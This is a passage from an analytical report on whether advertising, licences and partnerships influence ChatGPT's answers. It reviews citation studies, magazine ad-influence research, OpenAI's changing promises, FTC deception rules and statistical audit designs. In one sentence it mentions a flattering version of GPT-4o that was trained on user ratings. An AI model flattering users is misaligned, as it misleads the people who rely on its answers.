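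Axel Springer had the same deal with OpenAI throughout, so the licence alone cannot explain this gap. The two versions may search differently, or the web version may have hidden instructions that the API lacks. Some of the gap seems to come from a general preference for mainstream outlets, since the share of public broadcasters rose too, from 12.2% in the API to 34.6% on the web, though the Springer outlets gained proportionally more.

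Comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots holds welt.de's articles and reputation constant. Fink & Fuchs' *The new gatekeepers* summarises a study in which Agora, a German think tank, sent 675 news prompts to five systems. ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Google's AI Overview and Perplexity most often cited tagesschau.de, Claude cited ZDFheute and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's deal with Springer, which publishes welt.de, may be one reason.

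Different favourites do not prove a deal's influence, though. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations by models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. Models from different providers cited different news sources, but all concentrated heavily on a small number of outlets. We should therefore expect some concentration on one favourite even from a system without licences.

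The largest comparison is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell services to marketers. It covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence received 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for publishers without any licence. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's deals increased citations, because the same publishers' pages led by 46% across all seven platforms together. OpenAI may have signed publishers that chatbots in general cite often.

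A smaller comparison, limited to publishers that had signed only with OpenAI, is more telling. On ChatGPT, these publishers received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers, compared with 45% more on the other platforms. They therefore received about 46% more citations per page on ChatGPT than their general popularity would predict (2.12 / 1.45 = 1.46). OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe this as an association and do not claim that the licences caused it.

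Their measure also misses the main outcome, which is whether a page is cited at all. It divides citations by the number of pages cited at least once, so it leaves out pages that were never cited. If a licence added thousands of pages to the candidate set and each was cited once, the average per page could even fall.

News licences can also affect shopping advice. Lists of the best products made up 38.1% of the citations that licensed publishers received, while dated news articles made up 5.1%. A shoe that appears in a licensed magazine's list of the best running shoes may reach ChatGPT's answer through that list, even if its maker has never paid OpenAI.

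Blocking crawlers can affect how often chatbots cite a publisher more than a licence does when the publisher already allows crawling. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, reports a test of four AI tools with 100 news queries. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from its content, did not appear in ChatGPT's answers. Perplexity cited it for 36% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview. The *Guardian*, which has a licence deal with OpenAI, was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers. It was also the top source in Google's Gemini, at 53%, so the OpenAI deal probably explains little of its lead in ChatGPT.

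OpenAI did not favour anyone by respecting the BBC's wishes, and ignoring them would have been worse. But a deal with the BBC could presumably take its coverage from zero to substantial, whereas a deal with a publisher that allows crawling may only add to existing coverage. Since r₀ is an empty list of deals, the BBC is missing in both of the worlds we compare, and its coverage effect is zero. Under this definition, the BBC's absence is due to its own choice. That account is incomplete for a reader who wants to know whether the answer covers the most trusted reporting in the country.

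A licence does not guarantee that a publisher is credited correctly either. When Columbia University's Tow Center tested an early version of ChatGPT's search, it gave wrong or partly wrong source information for 153 of 200 news quotations, including some from OpenAI's partner publishers (The Decoder, *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*). Appearing in answers and being credited correctly are therefore separate outcomes.

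### When advertisers have better data

Advertisers could appear in more answers than other companies even if OpenAI gave them no advantage. A company that buys ads usually has a marketing team, and that team may also write clearer product pages and keep the company's product feed complete.

Suppose a shoe with a complete feed enters the candidate set for 40% of relevant questions, and a shoe with an incomplete feed for 20%. Suppose also that 90% of advertisers have complete feeds, compared with 40% of other companies. Advertisers' shoes then enter the set 38% of the time and other shoes 28% of the time, a ten-point gap, even though the software applies the same rule to every company.

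If these advertisers would have kept equally good feeds without buying ads, the gap is due to confounding, and cancelling the ads would not change coverage. The gap is harder to classify if companies improved their feeds because they started to advertise. Advertising then has a total effect on coverage, but only through the companies' own work on their feeds.

There is a good case against calling this influence. A company that has never bought an ad can do the same work and get the same result. Users benefit, since a chatbot with accurate prices and sizes gives better advice. To remove the effect, a provider would have to ignore good data from advertisers, which would be unfair and would make the answers worse. The provider also has little control over what merchants do with their catalogues.

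The opposing argument is that the user still sees a list tilted toward advertisers and doesn't benefit from knowing that the advertisers worked for their places. More importantly, the provider decides how much weight to give a complete feed, and it knows which companies tend to have one. To reward advertisers without mentioning them in the ranking rule, it could give extra weight to whatever they usually do well.

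OpenAI's ad tools might also create such a link without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Overview* of product feeds says that a feed uploaded through Ads Manager, the advertising tool, must meet one additional requirement for ads. It otherwise uses the same product fields as a search feed, where the search setting is on by default. If that default also applies to feeds uploaded for ads, a company that uploads its catalogue to advertise will also enter the unpaid results unless it opts out. Buying ads would then have caused its shoes to appear there, even though OpenAI had not favoured the company.

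Whether this gap should count as influence depends on what a company that doesn't advertise can get for the same effort. If it can send the same feed through another route and OpenAI processes both feeds alike, advertisers get no special treatment, and the gap reflects the work companies put in. The gap should count as influence if advertisers get something others cannot, such as staff who correct their feeds, faster approval or more frequent updates. The provider chooses to give these advantages, and they would improve an advertiser's coverage even if the software that ranks products had no access to advertising records.

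AdExchanger reports that Amazon has launched Conversational Briefs, a product that lets brands pay to affect what AI search tools produce. If a chatbot draws on material that a brand has paid Amazon to shape, the payment has influenced the answer, even though the chatbot's provider received none of the money and made no deal with the brand. Like the bloggers' reviews, this influence is outside what a provider can reasonably promise to prevent.

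### What happened at magazines and newspapers

Newspapers and magazines have long made the same promise as OpenAI. In 1996, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors at several finance publications, all denying that advertisers influenced what they published. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) tested such claims using mutual fund recommendations.

In an average year, 84% of fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on ads in *Money* magazine had at least one fund on its annual list of 100 recommended funds, compared with 7% of companies that had not advertised there. But large advertisers also manage more funds, so they have more chances to appear on the list. Among individual funds, 3.0% of those from large advertisers were listed, compared with 1.3% of those from non-advertisers. Even this smaller difference may not be an effect of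 advertising, because good funds might be more likely both to advertise and to earn a recommendation.

Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore compared funds of the same type in the same month, from 1997 to 2002. They adjusted for fees, past returns, ratings, size, mentions in other publications and how much each company advertised overall. They then tested whether a company that spent more in one magazine got more recommendations from it over the following year. The last column of the table gives the increase in a fund's chance of a positive mention when its company spends another $1 million in that magazine.

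| Publication | Share of ad revenue from funds | Predicted chance of a positive mention | Increase per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| *Kiplinger's* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | – | None found |
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | – | None found |

The increases are small in absolute terms but large relative to the chances in the previous column. At *Kiplinger's*, which had published the denials, $1 million of advertising more than doubled a fund's chance of a positive mention. The estimates imply that advertisers' funds replaced eight or nine of the 100 funds that would otherwise have made *Money*'s list. Without the advertising, the replacements would have narrowly missed the list, much as drug ads mostly affected choices between two reasonable treatments.

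Nobody assigned the ads at random, so an unmeasured difference between funds could still explain the pattern. Reuter and Zitzewitz acknowledge this but consider influence the most likely explanation. Companies that began to advertise in *Money* during the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it, which a lasting difference between companies would not explain. The null results for the newspapers also support influence, but less than they seem to, because the *Journal* column in the study reported news about funds and rarely recommended any.

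The contrast between magazines and newspapers fits OpenAI's argument that a company with other sources of revenue is under less pressure from advertisers. But it covers only five publications, which also differed in ways other than revenue.

Readers who followed the recommendations did not seem to lose money because of the ads, since the funds that the magazines would have chosen without advertising had similar returns later. The ads mainly hurt the funds that dropped off the list and the companies that ran them.

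An earlier study by Reuter, which the paper describes, is even closer to the example of the ten shoes. After adjusting for ratings in a magazine without ads, Reuter found that *Wine Spectator* rated advertisers' wines slightly higher than others. About half of the difference was associated with the magazine's choice of which advertisers' wines to taste again. *Wine Spectator* claims that its tastings are blind, but advertisers would have benefited from second tastings even if every tasting was fair.

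With fund recommendations, it is hard to separate advertisers' wishes from readers' interests, because readers may also want to hear about the funds they see advertised. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) studies car safety recalls, where the two conflict because carmakers would like newspapers to ignore a recall but readers want to know about the danger. It compares car advertising in US newspapers with coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014, and finds that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

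This is stronger evidence of influence in one respect. A popular carmaker probably advertises more and also has more customers among a paper's readers, which should lead to more coverage of its recalls, but the researchers found less. Other explanations are still possible. For example, light coverage might have attracted the ads, if carmakers prefer to advertise in papers that already pay little attention to recalls.

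### Omissions

A chatbot's answer can leave out a product without saying anything false, just as a newspaper can leave out a recall while every article it prints is accurate and fair. If ChatGPT recommends five good running shoes and the best one never reached the model, every sentence about the five can be true. Checking those sentences more carefully would not reveal the omission, because the missing shoe is not mentioned in any of them.

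A single omission also proves little, because it has many possible innocent explanations. A missing shoe may have been out of stock, its product feed may have had an error, or the software may have had room for only five products. OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT will not show every product is reasonable, but it could be used to explain any omission.

Users' reactions are unlikely to reveal the problem either. Yang found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources a model cited had a significant effect on user satisfaction. If users are equally satisfied whichever newspapers an answer cites, they probably won't object when it omits a newspaper or product they never expected to see.

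The magazine study could detect omissions because it used a database of almost all the funds that editors might have recommended. This made it possible to count the funds that editors passed over and check whether those funds' owners had advertised less. A similar study of ChatGPT would need a database of every product that the software could have retrieved for a question, along with each seller's deals with OpenAI at the time. OpenAI has much of this information, but shoppers see only the few products that ChatGPT shows them.

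## What the published promises exclude

OpenAI has published several versions of its promise, and they name different causes. On its help page, OpenAI states that "ads" do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "advertisers" have no ability to "shape, rank, or alter" them. When it announced its advertising principles in January 2026, OpenAI told users they need to trust that responses are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". These versions exclude the effects of different treatments: an ad, a company that buys ads, and the business of selling ads.

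### Ads, advertisers and advertising

The sentence about ads rules out an ad changing the answers in the conversation where it appears. It also rules out some influence through training. For example, if OpenAI rewarded the model for ad clicks, ads shown to some people in March could change the answers others received in September. Ads would then have influenced answers, even if no answer depended on the ad below it.

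Other influence through training is harder to describe as the influence of "ads". Suppose OpenAI gives return visits more weight in training because each visit now brings in ad revenue. It would do this whichever ads it was showing, so the cause is the ad business rather than any particular ad. Similarly, if the search software gave every shoe from a current advertiser a slightly higher score, even in conversations without ads, OpenAI could argue that no ad had influenced the answers.

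The sentence about advertisers is too strong if we take it literally. Any company, including an advertiser, can affect ChatGPT's responses by improving its product pages. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that some US businesses can now also publish a business agent, a separately labelled chat in ChatGPT. OpenAI builds the agent from instructions and a product feed that the business supplies, so an advertiser that writes the instructions shapes the agent's replies. The agent is free, and OpenAI's Benji Shomair said that the agent behind a paid Sponsored Agent "should be the same".

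OpenAI presumably means that buying ads gives a company no power over ChatGPT's ordinary responses. This would exclude the sale of favourable answers, which is probably what users fear most. It's less clear whether the promise excludes training on ad clicks. A brand that could raise its share of recommendations by attracting more clicks would be able to shape responses, but OpenAI wouldn't have sold it that ability. OpenAI could also still favour its advertisers on its own initiative.

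"Advertising", the broadest of the three subjects, covers ads, payments and the ad business, so it includes the extra weight on return visits that "ads" may miss. But "driven by" is weaker than "influenced by". If advertising raised the chance that the model recommends shoe brand B from 50% to 55%, OpenAI could say that usefulness still drove the responses. The sentence also describes what users need to trust, without strictly asserting that the responses deserve this trust. Few readers would notice the difference, and OpenAI surely wanted them to take the sentence as a promise.

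The versions also differ in tense. *Advertising Will Change AI*, written by dfewer for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, points out that OpenAI states its principles in the present tense and does not commit to keeping them. That is a fair reading of the principles, but OpenAI has made promises about the future elsewhere. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote on X that ads "will not influence" the answers. OpenAI's February announcement ends with a list of things that "will always remain true", the first being that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased".

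That last promise has no time limit, but it is otherwise vague. OpenAI does not specify what the answers are independent of, which could be ads, business partners or its own interests. Calling the answers "unbiased" goes too far, because Wang and colleagues found that language models can favour well-known companies even when nobody pays.

### How OpenAI explains the promise

OpenAI supports its promise with several more specific statements. The first is that ads run on "separate systems from our chat model". The separation cannot be complete, because the ad system reads the user's conversation. The promise depends on nothing passing from the ad system back to the chat model, but separate systems can still exchange data in both directions. The statement also covers only the chat model. It would be consistent with search software that favoured advertisers and with training that used ad clicks.

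OpenAI's statement that "by default, ChatGPT can't see the ads" is more precise. "ChatGPT" has to mean the model that writes the answers, since the ChatGPT app displays the ads. The statement rules out any direct effect of an ad's text unless the user shares the ad, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a list of advertisers.

OpenAI also states in its principles that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". This applies most directly to training, which is how developers optimise a model. Whether the promise excludes anything depends on how the company measures helpfulness. OpenAI presumably saw users' ratings as a sign of helpfulness when it trained the flattering version of GPT-4o on them. A company that sincerely saw return visits as a sign of helpfulness could make the same promise, even if it had started counting them because of ad revenue.

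Only the promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT specifies a quantity. It doesn't cover other measures of engagement, including the number of messages, return visits, ad clicks and purchases. The number of messages may matter more to the ad business than time does, because ads appear below responses. Suppose a typical user spends 20 minutes a day in ChatGPT with either of two versions of the model, but gets eight responses from the first and 12 from the second. The second version gives OpenAI 50% more places for an ad, and OpenAI could choose it for that reason without optimising for time spent.

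These explanations mostly concern how ChatGPT produces a single response, as do the help page's statements that responses are "generated independently" and that ads "are not integrated into responses". Neither statement covers how OpenAI trained the model or which products its search software can find.

### The promise about partnerships

Until November 2026, OpenAI did make a promise about coverage. It stated on its shopping help page that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Search Engine Journal quoted this sentence as current in September. By 15 November, OpenAI had replaced it with "Product results are not ads; how products and merchants are selected is described below."

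Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* credits the discovery to a post on X by Juozas Kaziukėnas, who found it on the website AI Visibility Journal. Neither Search Engine Roundtable nor AdExchanger reports an explanation from OpenAI. What AdExchanger calls the cynical take is that OpenAI is making room for marketing partnerships to influence ChatGPT's recommendations.

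The rest of the page gives this interpretation little support. The new sentence refers readers to a description of how ChatGPT selects products, but OpenAI did not change the factors listed there for choosing products or ranking merchants. OpenAI therefore withdrew a denial without announcing any new practice. Most of the other edits are small. For instance, OpenAI used to write that ChatGPT can show links to sites where users can "learn more or purchase", and now writes that it can "show available ways to purchase".

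OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason to delete the old sentence, which was not true. On the same page, OpenAI explained that its link to Shopify's catalogue helps Shopify merchants' products appear "more accurately and completely" in relevant conversations. That link is a partnership that influences product results, so a lawyer checking the page could have deleted the denial for this reason alone.

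Content licences may also have made the old sentence inaccurate. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Plays Favorites With 20+ Publishers* describes an analysis by David Konitzny, a researcher at Peec AI in Berlin. He found a field in the configuration of ChatGPT's news search that marked 12 publishers, including Condé Nast and Hearst, as providers. ChatGPT received finished summaries of their pages but only snippets from ordinary websites. In a sample of 1,000 cases, partners' summaries filled 70% of the first three positions in ranked lists and 23% of positions seven to ten.

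This is one researcher's reading of a configuration, and the article's author runs an agency that sells brand mentions, so the figures may be unreliable. Some of these publishers produce buying guides. If ChatGPT uses the guides to choose products, and licensed guides reach it in a better form, licences influence product results. None of OpenAI's promises about ads excludes this, because a licence is not an ad.

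Another possible reason for the edit is that OpenAI revised the shopping page to fit its new business products. *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, published on 10 November, announced the company's business agents and a hub where companies can manage their information. The timing suggests a connection, but there is no direct evidence of one.

Whatever the reason, users lost some protection, because the old sentence on the shopping page contained a denial that ChatGPT favoured retailers that had connected their catalogues, and the new one does not. Digiday's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT shopping tool promises 'in-depth' research* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI said its Shopping Research tool would not show favouritism, despite deals with Walmart, Etsy and Shopify merchants. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* still described whether ChatGPT favoured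 connected retailers as an open question.

OpenAI's relationship with Amazon shows what the old sentence added. According to Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*, Amazon buys ChatGPT ads for its Black Friday deals. Under a partnership announced in September, it also lets some US advertisers buy ChatGPT ads through its own ad-buying software. Suppose ChatGPT began to recommend products on Amazon more often because OpenAI wanted to please this sales partner. No ad would have caused the change, and Amazon might have got the same treatment without advertising. The old sentence would have excluded this, but the remaining promises arguably do not.

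Under the new sentence, merchants still cannot buy a place among product results, because OpenAI defines ads as "paid placements" and product results are not ads. But a partner could gain a place as a side effect of some other deal, without paying for the place itself.

### Promises that go out of date

OpenAI has also changed its rules on where ads may appear. In its February announcement, it said that during the test, ads were not eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health. Search Engine Journal reports that in April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but still did not allow them in sensitive personal conversations. OpenAI has added three updates to the announcement, most recently on 11 August, but has left the original wording in place.

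OpenAI's help page now rules out ads near "sensitive topics, including personal health", which drops the word "regulated" and changes "health" to "personal health". The rule in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, is more specific still and covers a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a family member or a close friend. An ad could therefore appear near a general question about knee braces under the current policy, but probably not under the February wording.

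The rules on who may advertise have also changed. Search Engine Journal reported in August that OpenAI did not allow ads for legal advice. The November policy permits them for licensed professionals in the United States. Approved US companies can also advertise personal loans, health insurance and medical tests, among other things.

SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in July. Ads appeared with 25.9% of all responses and 28.7% of those in the healthcare category. As Search Engine Journal points out, this does not show that OpenAI broke its placement policy, because the prompts were commercial queries and not accounts of people's illnesses. But anyone who had read only the February announcement would have expected few or no ads with healthcare responses.

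The help page still describes the ads as a test, so OpenAI cannot yet defend itself by saying that the February rule applied only "during our test".

The same could happen to the promise about answers. If OpenAI changed how it trains the model and reworded its help page, people could still read in the February announcement that ads do not influence answers. Changes to the help pages are also hard to follow, because the pages show only how recently OpenAI edited them, for example "12 hours ago", and not what it edited. Search Engine Roundtable had to compare the shopping page with an archived copy. Anyone checking whether OpenAI is keeping a promise therefore has to know when OpenAI made it and whether it still applies.

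### Comparing the promises

Business Standard reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had decided to keep its chatbot, Claude, completely ad-free, with no sponsored links next to conversations and no influence from advertisers on its responses. Without ads, there are no ad clicks to train on and no ad revenue to make return visits more valuable. A promise of no ads is also easier to check than a promise about influence, since users would see any ads. But Anthropic's promise does not cover every commercial relationship. A chatbot company without ads could still license news or take a commission on purchases, and either could affect which sources and products its answers cover.

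Google's position was less firm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that the company had no plans to add ads to its Gemini chatbot, according to the same report, but he did not rule them out if those plans changed. Storyboard18 notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described ads as a "last resort" before he confirmed that ChatGPT would get them. Hassabis's remark also concerned only Gemini. SE Ranking has recorded ads in Google's AI Mode, which answers questions within Google Search.

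In the table, "excluded" means the statement would be false if the influence existed, "not excluded" means it could still be true, and "unclear" means the answer depends on how we interpret the words. For coverage, the table considers only deals other than ads. It ignores the size of an effect because none of the companies mentions one.

| Statement | Per-response influence | Training-time influence | Coverage influence |
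|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ads do not influence answers | Excluded for ads, unclear for advertiser status | Excluded for ad clicks, unclear for other signals | Not excluded |
| OpenAI: advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses | Unclear | Unclear | Not excluded |
| OpenAI: responses are never driven by advertising | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| OpenAI: answers are optimised for helpfulness | Unclear | Unclear | Not excluded |
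| OpenAI: ads run on separate systems | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| OpenAI: by default, ChatGPT can't see ads | Excluded for ad text, not excluded for advertiser status | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| OpenAI: no optimising for time spent | Not excluded | Excluded for time spent only | Not excluded |
| OpenAI's shopping page before the change | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded for product results |
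| OpenAI's shopping page after the change | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude, no influence from advertisers | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Google DeepMind: no plans for ads in Gemini | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

OpenAI's technical statements rule out much less than its general ones, because a technical description covers only the part of the system it describes. Evidence for the technical statements is therefore not enough to support the general promise.

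### Consumer protection in the United States

According to dfewer, OpenAI's promise is "a marketing pitch, not an obligation". The contrast is less sharp in the United States, where companies have a legal obligation not to deceive people in their marketing. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, defines a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

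The FTC therefore looks at what reasonable consumers take a claim to mean, regardless of what the company intended. If they take it to mean more than one thing and one of those meanings is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority understands the claim that way.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 ChatGPT users what "Ads do not influence the answers" means. 700 think it means that the ad on their screen did not affect the answer, and 300 think it also means that OpenAI does not train the model on ad clicks. If OpenAI did train on ad clicks, the sentence would mislead those 300 people. The FTC could treat it as deceptive even though most users had understood it in a sense that was true. A more careful explanation on a help page might not correct the impression, since the FTC does not assume that people read the fine print.

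OpenAI would struggle to argue that the promise is immaterial. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and Simo introduced this one with the words "Most importantly". The company would have a better defence for its vaguer statements than for the claim that ads do not influence answers, which is factual. The FTC generally does not pursue subjective praise that consumers do not take literally, and "objectively useful" may be close to that, despite the word "objectively".

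Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), a company must also have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. The evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of gathering the evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company can therefore break the rule with a true claim if it lacked that evidence when it made the claim.

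OpenAI could use design documents and tests of the answer model to support the claim that an ad does not affect the answer above it. To extend that claim to training, it would also need records of which signals it used to train each model and choose it for release. Its public updates on users' trust, such as the "no impact on consumer trust metrics" it reported in March, provide neither kind of evidence.

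The FTC has acted against false claims of independence before. In 2020, LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle an FTC complaint. It had presented its information as objective but, according to the FTC, sold higher places in its rankings. That case was about deliberate sales, so it is a limited guide to what would happen if a model had learned to favour advertisers without anyone at the company intending it. In principle the company could still be liable, because the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive.

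In Canada, dfewer wants the law to treat undisclosed ad influence as deceptive marketing and to require independent audits of the separation between ads and answers. Unlike the FTC's approach, this would also require a company that had never promised independence to disclose that ads influenced its answers.

### The broad reading and the narrow one

Most people would read OpenAI's plain sentence broadly, to mean that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers through any route the company controls. On the narrow reading, the sentence is shorthand for the technical statements and covers only what happens while ChatGPT is producing a response.

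The narrow reading fits OpenAI's help page, which describes ads and answers as running on separate systems, with answers generated independently of ads. It is also the easiest reading for OpenAI's engineers to defend. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because the promise cannot sensibly cover everything that ad revenue pays for.

But OpenAI didn't limit the sentence this way when it asked for users' trust. It wrote "never by advertising", and on the company's podcast Asad Awan extended the principle to training. OpenAI benefits when the broad reading reassures people, so it shouldn't be able to rely on the narrow one if someone finds a problem. The FTC's rule on claims with several meanings follows the same reasoning.

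The broad reading is therefore better for training. If OpenAI rewarded its model for ad clicks, or chose between two models by their ad revenue, it would break its promise in the sense that users were entitled to rely on. Return visits are a harder case, because a company can have good reasons to care about them that are unrelated to ads.

Neither reading of "Ads do not influence the answers" covers product feeds, licences or sales partnerships, because these are not ads. The shopping page once assured users that such arrangements did not influence product results, but since November users have had only OpenAI's statement that the answers are "independent and unbiased".

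## What an outsider could show to be false

People outside OpenAI can ask ChatGPT questions, buy ads and record what reaches their phones, but they can't inspect the model, its training data or the company's records. They therefore have a much better chance of showing that a promise of no influence is false than that it is true.

### Why refuting the promise is easier than proving it

Strict independence requires answers to have the same probabilities with and without the ad in every conversation, so one conversation in which they differ refutes it. Suppose a researcher sends the same messages from thousands of accounts and randomly selects which accounts can get ads. If nothing else differs and the model recommends brand B to 60% of the accounts with ads and 50% of the others, strict independence is false. If the rate is 50% in both groups, the result applies only to that brand and those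 messages. Ads might still make the model recommend B more often in other conversations, such as when a user mentions a marathon.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that black-box tests, which observe only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot establish either interference or noninterference with certainty. Their first theorem covers interference. For any record that seems to show an effect, a system that ignores the protected inputs could have produced exactly the same outputs. For example, a chatbot that ignored ads could, by an extraordinary coincidence, recommend B more often in just those conversations that carried B's ad. The second theorem covers noninterference, since a chatbot could pass every test so far and still favour an advertiser in the next conversation.

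The theorems apply equally to both conclusions, but statistics helps much more with the first. As a researcher collects more data, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation for a difference, and the researcher can calculate how unlikely. No similar calculation covers conversations that nobody has tried. An outsider can't sample real conversations at random, because only OpenAI has them all. Tschantz and colleagues therefore offer a method for detecting interference and leave detecting noninterference to future work.

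Their method combines random assignment with a permutation test. Suppose a researcher opens ten identical accounts, picks five at random to receive ads, and asks each account 100 questions about shoes. B has a higher count in each of the five accounts with ads than in any of the others. Only one of the 252 ways to choose five accounts from ten puts the five highest counts in the group with ads, so if ads had no effect, the random draw would produce this result about 0.4% of the time. The calculation requires no assumptions about how ChatGPT works.

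The test also remains valid if the treatment of one account affects the results of another. Tschantz and colleagues found such effects when they studied Google's ads. In one run, browsers working alone received 37 different ads, while those working alongside seven others received 25. Three more runs showed the same pattern.

One surprising result could be a false alarm. A researcher who tests 20 brands separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one even if ads do nothing. Before announcing that ads influence answers about B, the researcher should repeat the test for B with new accounts. Comparing two groups that receive identical treatment also helps, because if the test often finds differences between them, its other findings are unreliable. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier study of Google's ads that ran the same user profile twice to measure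 how much the ads changed on their own.

### How many answers a test needs

Let p₁ be the probability that an answer mentions a brand without the treatment and p₂ the probability with it. A standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 answers in each group.

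| Mentions without the treatment | Mentions with it | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. SE Ranking collected more than 50,000 ChatGPT responses in July, so a well-equipped outsider could run any of these tests except the last. But small brands are the hardest to study because the model rarely mentions them.

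A researcher could instead look for something that should never happen without ads, such as a mention of a new brand that nobody has written about. If the brand is missing from all of 3,000 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, because a rate that low has a 5% chance of producing no mentions (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If people ask ChatGPT ten million questions about shoes in a month, a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 answers that mention the brand. More testing can lower this upper limit on the rate, but not to zero.

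### Comparing accounts with and without ads

The simplest comparison uses the Ads-Free setting on the Free plan. A researcher can open several hundred accounts and switch a random half of them to Ads-Free, so that the groups start out alike. But the setting also lowers the message limit and removes some tools, such as deep research. A difference between the groups' answers would therefore show that the setting changed the answers, but not that the ads did. Asking short questions that need no special tools reduces this problem, but doesn't rule out other differences in how OpenAI handles the two kinds of account.

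Comparing answers with and without Ads-Free is still useful, because OpenAI states that going Ads-Free does not change how ChatGPT answers. A difference in the answers to simple questions would contradict that statement, whatever caused the difference. Comparing free accounts with paid ones is less informative, since the plans may use different models.

Temporary Chats, which never carry ads, may offer a cleaner comparison with ordinary chats because the researcher can use the same account and plan for both. Temporary Chats also ignore the user's saved memories, which could change the answers, but a new account has no memories. The researcher would still have to assume that OpenAI gives both kinds of chat the same hidden instructions.

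In all these comparisons, many conversations in the group with ads won't contain an ad. According to figures from Similarweb and Graphite in the Polish article *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*, 43.4% of eligible US users see ads. Suppose ads raise B's mention rate from 10% to 12% but reach only 43.4% of the accounts. The average for the whole group is then 10.9%, and the test needs about 19,500 answers in each group instead of 3,800.

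The researcher has to count every account in the group it was assigned to, including accounts in the ad group that were shown no ads. Dropping those accounts would undo the random assignment. The ad system chooses where to show ads partly based on the conversation, so the remaining accounts would differ from the ad-free group in what the user and the model had written.

The conversation also has to be long enough to include an answer after the first ad, because an ad appears below an answer and can only affect later ones. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports that by 8 June, the ads of leading brands appeared at a median of 14 to 22 turns into the conversation. A researcher who asked only one question would usually finish before any ad appeared, so finding no difference would not be evidence that ads have no influence. A better script might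 have 25 messages, sent in the same order whatever the model replies. The replies will vary by chance, but until the first ad appears, they should not differ systematically between the groups.

Even a perfect version of this test would miss any advantage that B gets in every conversation for being an advertiser.

Captured network traffic is more useful as an aid to such tests than as a test itself. It can show exactly which ad arrived and when. It can also confirm that the ad is separate from the answer on the screen, as Emma Lurie and colleagues found in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). *Ads for Agents* cites that paper as the only audit known to its authors of ads in a working chatbot. But an ad can be separate from an answer and still affect it. Traffic alone would refute the promise only if it contained something like a list of advertisers in the data used to search for products.

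### Comparing countries before and after ads

OpenAI introduced ads in stages, by country, which allows a different comparison. According to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026), ads started in the United States in February, then in Australia, Canada and New Zealand on 16 April, the United Kingdom on 4 June, Japan and South Korea on 19 June, Brazil and Mexico in early August, and the European Union on 24 August.

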